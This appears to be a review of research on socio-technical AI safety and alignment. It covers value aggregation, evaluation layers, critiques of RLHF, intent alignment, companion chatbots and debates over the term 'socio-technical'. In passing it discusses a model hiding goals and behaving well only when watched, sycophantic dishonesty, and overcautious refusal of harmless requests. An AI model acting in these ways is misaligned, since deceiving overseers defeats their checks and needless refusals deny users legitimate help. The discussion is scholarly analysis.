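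There is some evidence that people's stated reasons help in estimating what they value. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) found that explicitly addressing inconsistencies between people's choices and their stated motives improved the estimates. However, the paper's disambiguation strategy did not do much better than similar methods.

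Aggregating people's values involves a moral choice. Suppose five participants each divide one unit of importance between safety and freedom, and give safety 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. A "utilitarian" consensus, meaning the value with the smallest total distance from all participants, is 0.8. An "egalitarian" consensus, which minimises the largest distance from any participant, is 0.45, halfway between the extremes. The utilitarian result is 0.7 away from the dissenter who gave 0.1, while the egalitarian result is within 0.35 of everyone but matches nobody's view. The egalitarian result is also easier to manipulate. If the dissenter falsely reports 0, it moves to 0.4, while the utilitarian result stays at 0.8.

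Liscio and colleagues suggest computing several consensuses when people fall into clusters. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up this idea by estimating separate value systems for different groups. The paper also distinguishes value inference from *value learning*, which means finding out from human examples how well a decision serves a value. For example, a system could know that Amber ranks inclusion first without knowing how much a particular mask rule would harm inclusion.

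In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) combine the work on norms with the work on values. They treat a principal and its agent as a pair, in which the agent supplies automation and the principal remains accountable. The system is in "equilibrium" when its norms fit its members' values. It may be out of equilibrium because a vaccination rule remains in force after the pandemic ends, most passengers ignore a mask rule, or a rule conflicts with someone's religion. The organisation can then revise the norm, or its members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them.

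Changing the members' values is the more worrying option, because an organisation can persuade people to want what it already requires and so reach equilibrium without becoming any better. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want measurements that distinguish people who accept a norm from people who obey out of fear, and they say some disobedience may be desirable. Their proposals are a research agenda and do not yet include a working system, so it is unclear whether anyone could make that distinction reliably.

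### Choices that measurement cannot settle

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that better inference could fully solve value alignment. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from *normative indeterminacy*, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. More data may help if the software has missed Amber's settled view of masks. But if a town has never considered whether drones may film its streets, it has no settled view to discover, and the drones' arrival will affect what people come to think.

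Dobbe and colleagues relate the difficulty to the philosophical problem of vagueness. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers say there is an exact number, though nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues see the same attitude in researchers who try to learn human preferences from behaviour. Other philosophers say no exact boundary exists in the world. In AI, this corresponds to the view that values are plural and no formula can cover them. People who hold this view often refuse a system outright. A third group says each community draws the boundary through its own use of the word. Here they place much fairness research, with its many definitions of bias and its search for equitable outcomes.

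They find each response incomplete because behaviour can be hard to observe without intrusive surveillance, refusal alone does not produce a better alternative, and a definition of bias does not settle whose definition should count. The pairing of philosophies with research fields is somewhat too simple, since a researcher can learn preferences from behaviour without believing that every moral question has an exact answer. But the argument for deliberation does not depend on the pairing.

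Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a choice *hard* when the options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose a city must choose between a face recognition system that finds more missing children and a ban that protects everyone's privacy. If the two options were exactly equal, improving the system so that it found one more child per decade would settle the matter, but many people would still find it unsettled. A reward model that gives each option a single score cannot represent this situation, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to recognise such choices and leave them to the people affected.

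Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in an earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, as an example of the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare members of Congress with public arrest photographs. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members, and a disproportionate share of the false matches, 40%, were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

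Part of this dispute was technical, since a stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches. But Amazon was judging the service by its agreements with customers, while the ACLU was asking how to protect the public from police who use it. Choosing a threshold does not settle the ACLU's question, or whether engineers should make the tool ready for cities or cities should reform before they use it.

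Dobbe and colleagues ask developers to plan for disagreement at every stage. During design, developers should decide openly what the system may model, and they should still be able to decide not to build it. During training, they should agree on which tests would be adequate for the people affected as well as for customers. After release, people should be able to leave (*exit*) and to press for changes (*voice*). In the later version of the argument, Dobbe and colleagues follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating dissent as feedback. An unanticipated objection may show that the specification is wrong, but an optimiser trained on past data might treat it as noise.

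In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) offer a way to find the choices a field has already made. They ask what the field *values*, how its *optimisation* relates to the world outside the model, how it reaches *consensus* and what it does about *failure*. They compare AI safety, fairness research and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", which covers robots and other physical systems that work around people.

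| Axis | AI safety | Fairness research | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Learning what people want | Fair distribution of decisions | Precise control |
| Optimisation | Designing incentives that lead to a chosen end | Classifying cases correctly at one moment | Keeping the system out of dangerous states |
| Consensus | Forecasts by technical experts | Debate across disciplines and with those affected | Certification by regulators and industry |
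| Failure | Preventing it by design, with an off-switch | Letting people contest decisions | Keeping the system stable and able to fail safely |

Dean and colleagues apply the axes to consumer drones. Robotics engineers would calculate whether a drone can hit anyone. Fairness researchers would examine whom its camera misidentifies, and might reject using drones for surveillance at all. Safety researchers would worry about swarms whose goals diverge from human ones. A manufacturer could therefore call a drone "safe" after satisfying one group of experts and ignoring the other two. The table simplifies each field as it stood in 2021, but the four questions do not depend on that description.

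### Who may decide that a system is aligned?

Suppose the minister responsible for the welfare agency announces that its fraud system is aligned. A systems engineer could test part of this claim by following cases from the algorithm's warning to the caseworker, the stopped payment and the appeal. She might find that the agency had cut off 1% of innocent claimants, but that wouldn't show whether 1% is acceptable. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since they doubt that such a system has a single controlling value or that everyone would agree on it if it did. In practice, whoever commissions the audit will probably decide what error rate is acceptable.

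The multi-agent approach gives the claimant more standing. One norm might be:

Prohibition(agency, claimant, welfare scheme, the claimant's appeal is pending, the agency stops payment)

If the agency breaks this rule, the claimant can point this out herself without waiting for an auditor. But somebody still has to write the rule. Singh wants members to consent to their roles, but he also discusses the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism that "tacit" consent binds people who never agreed to anything, and he notes that people click through terms they cannot negotiate. A claimant who needs the money for food is in much the same position. Liscio and colleagues add ways for people to challenge the inferred values, which helps, but an official must still choose between a consensus of 0.8 and one of 0.45.

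The best answer to who should set the standard comes from Dobbe and colleagues, who say the people affected should set it through a process that remains open to objection. Their distinction between exit and voice explains why this matters especially for welfare. A dissatisfied shopper can go elsewhere, but a claimant cannot choose another state, so she needs a say in how this one treats her. However, they leave much of the procedure unsettled, including who decides which people count as affected and when discussion stops. The agency must also keep making payments in the meantime. They also go too far in making deliberation a goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. A well-run public meeting can approve a system that ruins innocent people, and it would be odd to call that system safe because the discussion was good.

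In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, analysing 85 in full, and reached a compatible view. They define alignment as an ongoing process that must, among other things, balance the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. The minister's announcement is at best provisional under this definition, which also doesn't specify who should do the balancing.

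More people can be given the authority to declare a system misaligned than to declare it aligned. A claimant who loses her payments during an appeal can prove that the agency broke its own rule, but neither she, the engineer nor the minister can prove alone that the rules are good enough. The minister's claim would be stronger if the minister named the standard, the people who chose it and the body that could overturn it.

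## AI safety: the word as the name of a wider research programme

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Many of them had concentrated on future systems more capable than people, while researchers on fairness and accountability studied harm from systems already in use. In 2023 governments and companies were deciding which research to fund as AI safety, so the question of who sets the standard extended to the whole field. In the dispute over which work counted as safety, "socio-technical" came to stand for the view that researchers should study the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself.

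A British summit on AI safety that November sharpened the dispute. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the government's announcement focused on "frontier AI", meaning emerging and future systems that might greatly surpass existing ones. In a speech timed to coincide with the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, noted that even this broader speech tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". Whoever defined safety would therefore influence a good deal of policy.

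### Lazar and Nelson's case

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already objected to the narrower definition. Their article in the journal *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, starts from the observation that the rapid spread of language models had worried people, and that many were looking to AI safety research for answers. They add that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems, and that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. The field was still young, and priorities set at that point might last.

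The third premise is that the field's prevailing agenda was technical and could not answer some critical questions. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from an American research institute, names two of them, which are what accountability the public needs from AI companies and how to govern a technology that may transform society. The last premise, as Lazar summarises it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, is that the risks of AI arise within the broader socio-technical systems to which the technology belongs. Lazar and Nelson conclude that "only" a socio-technical approach can truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

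These premises support the conclusion if "only" means that no approach will work if it ignores people and institutions, because even a perfect technical fix needs somebody to adopt it. They do not show that technical work contributes little, which is another way to read "only". Lazar seems to intend the first reading, since he has called for deep technical work together with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. The premise about money is weaker than it looks. Companies that cut one team while funding another reveal their priorities, but technical safety research did not necessarily cause the cuts.

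Data & Society reports that the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee also warned against "a narrow view of AI safety" and recommended that the US AI Safety Institute address both the engineering of models and broader societal concerns.

### Joining two research communities

In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day workshop at Stanford for AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the workshop, reported that he and others were planning further events to develop "sociotechnical AI safety" into a subfield.

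*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes how far apart the two groups were. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told participants that it had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The community had its own forums, forecasting sites, career advice and prizes. These helped the field grow quickly but also made it easy to exclude outsiders from the discussion.

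Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered safety researchers a reason to care about this on their own terms. He and Simon Zhuang had studied optimisers that pursue a proxy which leaves out some of the things a person values. Under certain assumptions, such an optimiser eventually takes resources away from the omitted things, and the result becomes arbitrarily bad for the person. Hadfield-Menell then extended the argument from omitted features to omitted people.

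Suppose, for example, that three groups each have 10 units of some limited resource, and each group's welfare is the logarithm of its share. A developer builds a system to raise welfare but measures only groups A and B. The best division by that measure is 15 units for A, 15 for B and none for C. This leaves C worse off than before the system existed, and its welfare falls without limit as its share approaches zero. The result depends on the groups' interests being independent. If a service that helps A also helps C, leaving C out of the measurements may do no damage. Some participants also doubted how well the formal argument fits real systems.

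Two AI companies presented attempts to include more people. Researchers from Google DeepMind asked focus groups from four communities marginalised in the United States to discuss a model's replies, then distilled the discussions into rules. The rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model it trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Participants at the workshop questioned whether a process run by a leading developer could confer democratic legitimacy, and whether keeping only rules with broad support would favour majorities. Many also thought that RLHF comes too late in a model's development.

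A second attempt to connect the communities came mostly out of another 2023 workshop, in Berkeley. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) draws on AI ethics, science and technology studies, and the older literature about machines that escape human control. Its fourteen authors include Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California. The paper makes fifteen proposals under three headings: governing AI, understanding AI systems and improving AI's effects on society. Some proposals, such as making models easier to interpret, would fit easily into a technical laboratory. Others concern legal liability, support for whistleblowers and ways for citizens to deliberate about AI.

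The agenda also connects topics from the two sides. On combining people's preferences, for example, Curtis and colleagues say that no formula can settle who should have a say, how to measure what they want or how to add up the results. They recommend using formal methods inside institutions that can negotiate over those questions, and they warn of "democracy washing" if companies consult the public without giving it real power. They dropped proposals that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but it leaves out some of the most direct ways to change incentives, which Lazar had put at the centre of the problem.

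### One harm through three layers

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the general position into a plan for testing. They borrowed a principle from safety engineering: testing each component separately cannot show that a complex system is safe. They divided evaluation into three layers, covering the model's capabilities, its interaction with people and its effects on wider society.

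Their main example is misinformation. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. At the *capability* layer, a tester would check whether an image generator can produce a convincing picture of an event that never happened. For text, testers compare a model's statements with sources such as Wikipedia, or count the false answers the model has learned from human writing. These tests are useful early warnings, but falsehood is a poor measure of danger. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but will mislead nobody, and a genuine photograph may mislead many people if somebody attaches a false claim to it.

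At the *human interaction* layer, researchers study whether people believe what they see. They may ask volunteers to tell real images from synthetic ones, or measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's beliefs. Results may differ between readers who know the Pentagon and those who don't. Researchers can also test remedies such as labelling. There is some evidence that labelling some items as fake makes people more inclined to trust unlabelled ones.

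The news reports and the fall in share prices belong to the *systemic impact* layer. Researchers at this layer ask how much false material circulates, whether trust in the news declines and whether anyone corrects mistakes. They can forecast such effects but can measure them only after release, when many other things are also changing. To help isolate the cause, they can compare places with different access to the same AI system, as one team did in a study of activity on the programming site Stack Overflow.

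The layers can give conflicting results. In this invented comparison, two models each write 1,000 replies:

| Layer | What the tester counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | False replies | 40 | 20 |
| Human interaction | False replies that readers believe | 10 | 18 |
| Systemic impact | False beliefs that remain after newspapers publish corrections | 10 | 6 |

Model B makes fewer mistakes, but it writes so confidently that readers accept nearly all of them. Model B's mistakes are about national news, so newspapers correct many of them, while Model A's are about local matters that nobody checks. A developer who stopped at the first layer would choose B, one who stopped at the second would choose A, and one who examined all three would choose B because its mistakes are more likely to be corrected.

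When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023, they found few above the capability layer. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. The field has changed a great deal since, so these figures describe only the evaluations available then. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adopts its three layers to discuss what to do when people disagree about how to rate a model's replies.

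The capability layer is less technical than its name implies, because the opinions of the people who rate replies influence the model. Weidinger later led the STAR study of how the choice of people who attack and rate a model affects the results. The layers also don't define how many false beliefs are too many. Weidinger and colleagues accept this and say that every evaluation involves comparing results with somebody's idea of "safe enough".

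### Can "helpful, honest, harmless" deliver safety?

Developers often use RLHF to make a chatbot "helpful, honest and harmless", three criteria that researchers at the AI company Anthropic chose in 2021, partly because they were simple and memorable. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that the training has improved language models in various ways but argue that it is "woefully insufficient" for safety. Their co-author Roel Dobbe had earlier argued that some choices in AI have no agreed standard for a system to learn.

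Their argument begins with the criteria. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and raters judged harmlessness by choosing the less harmful of two replies, even if both were harmful. The Bradley-Terry formula supports this objection because it uses only the gap between scores, so a reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two replies is better but not whether either is acceptable. Developers can reduce the problem by offering a refusal as one of the two replies.

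The objection to honesty is less convincing. Dahlgren Lindström and his co-authors say that language models cannot introspect, so a phrase like "I'm not sure" reflects patterns in text rather than the model's real uncertainty. But the Anthropic researchers also wanted a model to be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A tester can check this by counting how many of those answers are right, whether or not the model can introspect.

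The criteria also conflict. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. A model trained to please may become less honest, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Making a chatbot easier to talk to may also mislead people about what they are talking to. Raters who work for Western companies also have reason to give the answers they think their employers want.

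Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude from this that value alignment is "an impossible task, if seen from a purely technical point of view". They argue that values differ between communities and change over time, and that no collection of ratings can cover every situation in which people use a general-purpose model.

The conclusion follows if value alignment means finding one fixed standard that suits everybody everywhere, but it does not show that partial alignment is useless. Engineers still have reason to improve brakes, even though good brakes alone cannot make a road safe. The Anthropic researchers themselves wrote that whoever deploys an AI system must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they achieve it.

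As an alternative, Dahlgren Lindström and his co-authors want people to negotiate a system's safety requirements where they will use it. They also want developers to stop building large general-purpose models in favour of smaller ones with limited purposes. A model that only answers questions about train times would face few conflicts of value. But people use general models because they can do many things, and the case for giving them up needs a comparison of benefits and harms that a critique of RLHF doesn't provide.

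### The case for keeping alignment narrow

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, avoids most of these questions in his definition of the problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used "intent alignment" for the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". His stereotypical example of misalignment is a system that aims to produce paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

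The important word in Christiano's definition is "trying". He would call a digital assistant aligned if it ordered apples because it had wrongly concluded that its user wanted them. If it had correctly worked out that the user wanted pears, but ordered apples to serve some other goal, he would call it misaligned, even if the user happened to enjoy them. He treats moral errors in the same way as other mistakes. He thinks they matter, but that correcting them is a separate problem from alignment.

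Christiano prefers this definition because he thinks a broader one includes many less urgent problems that probably need quite different techniques. Designing an appeals procedure for welfare claimants is valuable, but it won't reveal whether a model has hidden goals. If designing such procedures and detecting hidden goals are both called "alignment", a government could fund the first and believe it has made progress on the second. Hidden goals could also defeat socio-technical safeguards. A capable system might behave well whenever people were watching, and so pass tests at all three of Weidinger's layers. An appeals body could do little about a system that was deceiving the officials who ran it.

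Alignment researchers disagree about the word "alignment". On their forums, some object that it had a broader meaning before Christiano narrowed it, and that his problem should keep the longer name "intent alignment". Those who use his narrower sense would lose very little, since the longer name still identifies the problem exactly.

Some of the strongest replies come from people who take the technical problem seriously. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, a co-author of the research agenda, asks whose intentions a system should follow. If very capable systems obey their developer, power becomes extremely concentrated. If they obey each user, the result may resemble anarchy, although he allows that people might adapt their norms if the change came smoothly.

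He also argues that progress on alignment can increase danger for a time, which he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one is useful enough to deploy while it still makes mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a system fails at half its tasks, so nobody uses it and it causes no failures. Engineers then reduce the failure rate to 2%, customers give it 10,000 tasks, and 200 go wrong. If the rate fell to 0.1%, customers might give it 50,000 tasks, and 50 would go wrong. The system improved technically at each step, but the number of failures rose at first because customers began to use it.

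In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) tells technical researchers on the Alignment Forum that no field, including technical alignment, is certain to help humanity. Many of them would like to find such a field so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Pi (2025) challenges the assumption that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Pi also objects that safety researchers neglect the institutional power that shapes their agendas and rely too much on closed communities of experts.

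These replies show that it is wrong to infer that a system is safe because it does what its operator wants. Christiano's definition does not imply this, since a system could be perfectly intent-aligned with a tyrant. The replies also do not make the narrow problem less urgent. If officials cannot trust a system to do what they intend, improving their intentions will not be enough. The narrow definition is therefore worth keeping for one problem within AI safety, but it would be a mistake to define the whole field by it.

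### Alignment inside one person, and across a country

The apple example assumes that the user's wishes exist before the assistant acts. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They begin with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting to, and who compared the experience to having his mind hacked. They report that users of Character AI, an AI companion service, spend on average four times as long in conversation as ChatGPT users do.

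*Socioaffective alignment* concerns how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user. Kirk and her co-authors expect such relationships to deepen as systems adapt to individuals and perform more tasks for them. A user may come to feel that each side affects the other, that no other system could replace this one, and that their conversations form a continuous history. The concept applies whether or not the system feels anything.

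Suppose a lonely man decides to talk to an AI companion for two hours a week. Six months later he wants to talk to it for three hours a day and has stopped calling his friends. The companion always did what he wanted at the time, but talking to it helped change what he wanted. Even to judge whether the system follows his wishes, a researcher must first decide whether his original wishes or his later ones should count.

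Kirk and colleagues present socioaffective alignment as an addition to socio-technical alignment rather than a replacement for it. Socio-technical research "zooms out" to institutions, markets, cultures and conflicts between groups, while socioaffective research "zooms in" on conflicts within one person, such as between immediate pleasure and long-term well-being. For the companion, socio-technical research would cover whether the company earns more when users stay longer, and socioaffective research would cover whether the man would endorse what he has become.

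The division is helpful, but it makes "socio-technical" narrower than it was in Weidinger's framework, where the human interaction layer included overreliance, misplaced trust and effects that appear only after repeated use. Iason Gabriel is an author of both papers, so the word's scope varies even within one researcher's publications. The older studies of work don't fit the division neatly either, since Trist treated miners' job satisfaction as an outcome of a socio-technical system.

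*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026), a paper on government policy, uses the word at the largest scale. It defines technical alignment as a system's capacity to carry out its operator's intentions faithfully, and socio-technical alignment as aligning a whole socio-technical system with "collective welfare". A model could meet the first definition but not the second if, for example, it faithfully helped a company exploit its customers. Wa Nkongolo therefore wants regulators to examine the organisation that deploys a model and the institutions around it, and to turn public values into enforceable duties such as impact assessments and public registers of AI systems.

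According to Wa Nkongolo, technical alignment rests on the assumption that a system is safe if it does what it is told. That is a fair criticism of some company statements but not of Christiano, who separates intent from everything else that might go wrong. The larger difficulty is that governments can disagree about what "collective welfare" requires. In Wa Nkongolo's comparison of national policies, the European Union emphasises fundamental rights while China emphasises social stability and state security. A chatbot that refuses to discuss criticism of the government might therefore count as aligned by China's standard and as a violation of rights by the EU's. Regulators in both places could examine the model, the company and the surrounding institutions with equal care and still reach opposite conclusions.

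## The criticism that the term is overloaded

Researchers have applied "socio-technical" to a coal face, a bail hearing, a set of formal norms, a research programme and the AI policy of a whole country, and some of them think this range of uses has made the term less useful. A term is overloaded when it has several meanings in one literature and readers cannot tell which one a writer intends. Critics say this of "socio-technical", but some also say that the word no longer means anything, or that people use it mainly to look responsible. These complaints are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence, because a word can have several clear meanings without being empty, and a company can use a clear word insincerely.

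Critics of "socio-technical" tend to call it "fragmented", "inconsistent" or "misunderstood". The word "overloaded" comes from the related argument about "alignment". *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the use of "alignment" for both making a system pursue a chosen goal ("Aimability") and choosing a good goal ("Goalcraft"). Respondents to the writer's Twitter polls split fairly evenly between the two definitions.

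### Too many meanings

Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, say that interpretations of "sociotechnical AI" have become "fragmented" as the phrase has spread. Some scholars use it to study how technology relates to the people around it, others how it relates to values, and others how it relates to institutions. Others hold that technology, people and institutions are entangled. Mehrotra and colleagues fear that this variety will make it harder to set coherent rules for AI.

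The criticism that "socio-technical" is overloaded predates ChatGPT. *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung in Anlehnung an Vesters Sensitivitätsmodell* (2021), a German study of the ride-hailing company Uber, reports that people have used "socio-technical system" very inconsistently ever since the Tavistock research. To illustrate this, it quotes Günter Ropohl, a professor of technology, who argues that a computer becomes a real computer only as part of a unit with a person. When someone types a letter, he says, neither the person nor the machine does the word processing alone. Ropohl's example of a socio-technical system is therefore one person using one computer, though he adds that the machine already contains other people's work.

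*The AI Alignment Problem in Socio-Technical Systems*, a post on the LessWrong forum, finds the same range of scales in alignment research. Its examples include the claim that every issue with language models is socio-technical, a case study of a restaurant, and the remark that whether an AI system does what people intend depends partly on its users. The writer compares readers of this literature to the blind men who each touched a different part of an elephant.

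*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes differences between fields. AI safety researchers worry most about extinction, fairness researchers about inequality, and robotics engineers about accidents. Each field has its own idea of the gap between what people want from a system and what technical methods achieve, and the paper calls these ideas "inconsistent". Andrus and colleagues say this makes it hard to tell whether a course or research project that claims to serve the public interest actually does.

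Much of this variety is harmless. Biologists call both a cell and a forest a system, and nobody confuses the two. Other cases are more confusing. Policy writers often use "socio-technical" as the opposite of "techno-solutionism", the belief that social problems have simple technical solutions. But in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) use "sociotechnical dogmatism" for the view that only better technology can cure society's imperfections, which they say resembles solutionism. They contrast it with "sociotechnical skepticism", which stresses the unacceptable risks of AI, and defend a "sociotechnical pragmatism" between the two. Their adjective names what these attitudes are about and doesn't endorse any of them. A reader who learned the word from policy briefs could easily mistake "sociotechnical dogmatism" for stubborn opposition to technical fixes.

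### No meaning left

Mehrotra and his colleagues also describe the terminology as "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Some proponents apply the term so broadly that this criticism is plausible. A page on Microsoft's research website calls work, politics, knowledge and creativity sociotechnical. Data & Society's *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher* assumes that no purely technical system exists. If so, calling a system socio-technical does not distinguish it from any other system.

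The term can still distinguish one way of studying a system from another. Chen and Metcalf take roughly this view in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Data & Society, 2024), where they call the socio-technical perspective an empirical method for observing how technologies operate in a broader context. They concede that even a system in a laboratory is socio-technical, but they distinguish two ways of analyzing it. A technical analysis checks whether the code works and meets the customer's specification, while a socio-technical analysis examines what happens once the system reaches people outside the laboratory, and why. On this account, a study that only measures a program's accuracy is not socio-technical, even if the program belongs to a socio-technical system.

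The most developed version of this criticism again concerns the term "alignment". In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) see parallels between the way researchers talk about aligning language models and what political theory calls an empty signifier. This is a word, such as "the people" in a political speech, that can unite groups with different demands because it has no fixed content. To remedy this, they propose asking which dimensions of a model's behaviour a study treats as important, how it defines them, and who supplied the definitions.

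The argument applies only partly to "socio-technical". A phrase such as "a socio-technical approach to AI" can be an empty signifier in a speech or a funding call. But the word has a definite meaning in Singh's discussion of formal organisations and Selbst's discussion of court cases, and a reader could disagree with either. Some uses can therefore fairly be called "hollow", but the evidence does not show that the word itself is.

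### Looking responsible

Mehrotra and his colleagues began a literature review partly to investigate critics' claim that people use the word "socio-technical" to look good. On 15 October 2024 they searched three academic databases and retrieved 1,525 articles. They planned to screen titles and abstracts, read the full texts that passed, and record how each article defines the word, what it includes in the system, and how the definition affects its methods. At their stated pace of 100 articles every two weeks, the whole set would take about seven months.

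Their 2025 workshop paper gives preliminary findings on the definitions only. It sorts the literature into three modes of use:

- *Instrumental* use borrows the language without much of the theory, to make a technical product more marketable, more legitimate or easier to pass off as compliant. A team may add a checklist of social considerations at the end of a project, or a company may publish principles that nobody has the means to enforce.
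- *Implementation-oriented* use tries to change how people build and deploy AI, for example through participatory design or audits in the place of use.
- *Critical* use challenges the technical approach itself, by asking whose knowledge counts, who gains from a system, and what labour and resources went into it.

Mehrotra and his co-authors say the critical mode risks becoming so theoretical that it has little practical effect. They also allow that instrumental use may reflect an honest but limited understanding, which makes a shallow checklist weaker evidence of an intent to deceive.

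The paper does not report how many articles fall into each mode, so it cannot show that instrumental use is common. It also names no article whose writers used the word insincerely. The team does not appear to have published the full review since. ICAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a Dutch research consortium's account of a New Delhi session on the "sociotechnical turn", repeats the "fragmented" claim in almost the same words and mentions no completed review.

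Two other papers make related accusations about different behaviour. Chen and Metcalf say that "sociotechnical" may be "among the most misunderstood" terms in AI policy, and that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social difficulties that they think lie outside an engineer's job. Engineers who do this disclaim responsibility, whereas Mehrotra's instrumental user claims credit for it. Andrus and colleagues observe that whole fields gain authority over public problems by presenting them as technically solvable. This may happen even when every researcher is sincere.

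A reader can check whether "socio-technical" adds anything to a particular document by deleting it and asking whether any of the work described would change. If a company's safety plan would still involve the same tests on the same model, the word added nothing. This check doesn't reveal why the company used the word, but the criticism applies whatever the reason.

Chen and Metcalf also believe that imprecise use has made "sociotechnical" governance an easy target in the American "culture war" over AI, where opponents treat any concern about discrimination as hostile to innovation. Their claim is doubtful, because the White House told NIST to remove references to "climate change" and "misinformation", which are clearer terms, but not to "socio-technical". Defining a term clearly may have other benefits, but it does little to stop attacks from people who understand the term and dislike it.

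### How 281 papers define desirable behaviour

The most detailed counts come from *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), which has its own definition of the term. It says that socio-technical alignment "concerns the social desirability of AI behavior". Dönmez and Falenska wanted to find out whether researchers specify what makes behaviour desirable, and to whom.

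The researchers started with papers from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research. Removing entries without an English abstract left 37,260. A program kept the 1,089 whose abstracts matched at least two of seven keywords: "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforcement", "preferences" and "sociotechnical". The researchers grouped these by topic and discarded irrelevant groups, such as medical text and code generation, which left 790. Three annotators read all 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of those, 281 had a socio-technical focus and dealt with text.

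A second round of topic modelling sorted the 281 abstracts into ten clusters by vocabulary, and Dönmez and Falenska combined these into seven framings.

| What the papers treat alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising replies against human preferences | 75 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping a model within safety rules, even when users try to break them | 32 |
| Fitting a particular user or purpose | 25 |
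| Carrying alignment from one language to another | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |
| Fitting values (28), morals (22) or cultural norms (16) | 66 |

The annotators separately labelled each paper's alignment target, the behaviour that the study wants from the model. Their most common label was "underspecified", which they used when an abstract did not clearly state a target. Dönmez and Falenska also found that researchers confuse targets with normative concepts, which people use to judge whether behaviour is desirable. Safety and fairness are targets, while values, moral judgments, norms and preferences are normative concepts. A researcher who writes of "aligning a model with human values" may have recorded only which of two replies some raters preferred, perhaps because it was shorter.

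The distinction between values, norms and moral judgments comes from social science. Values, such as equality, are broad priorities that apply across situations. Norms, such as disclosing one's sources, are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting. Moral judgments, such as "lying is wrong," carry a stronger sense of obligation and justify blame. A chatbot could share a group's values and still break its norms, for example by using an elderly stranger's first name.

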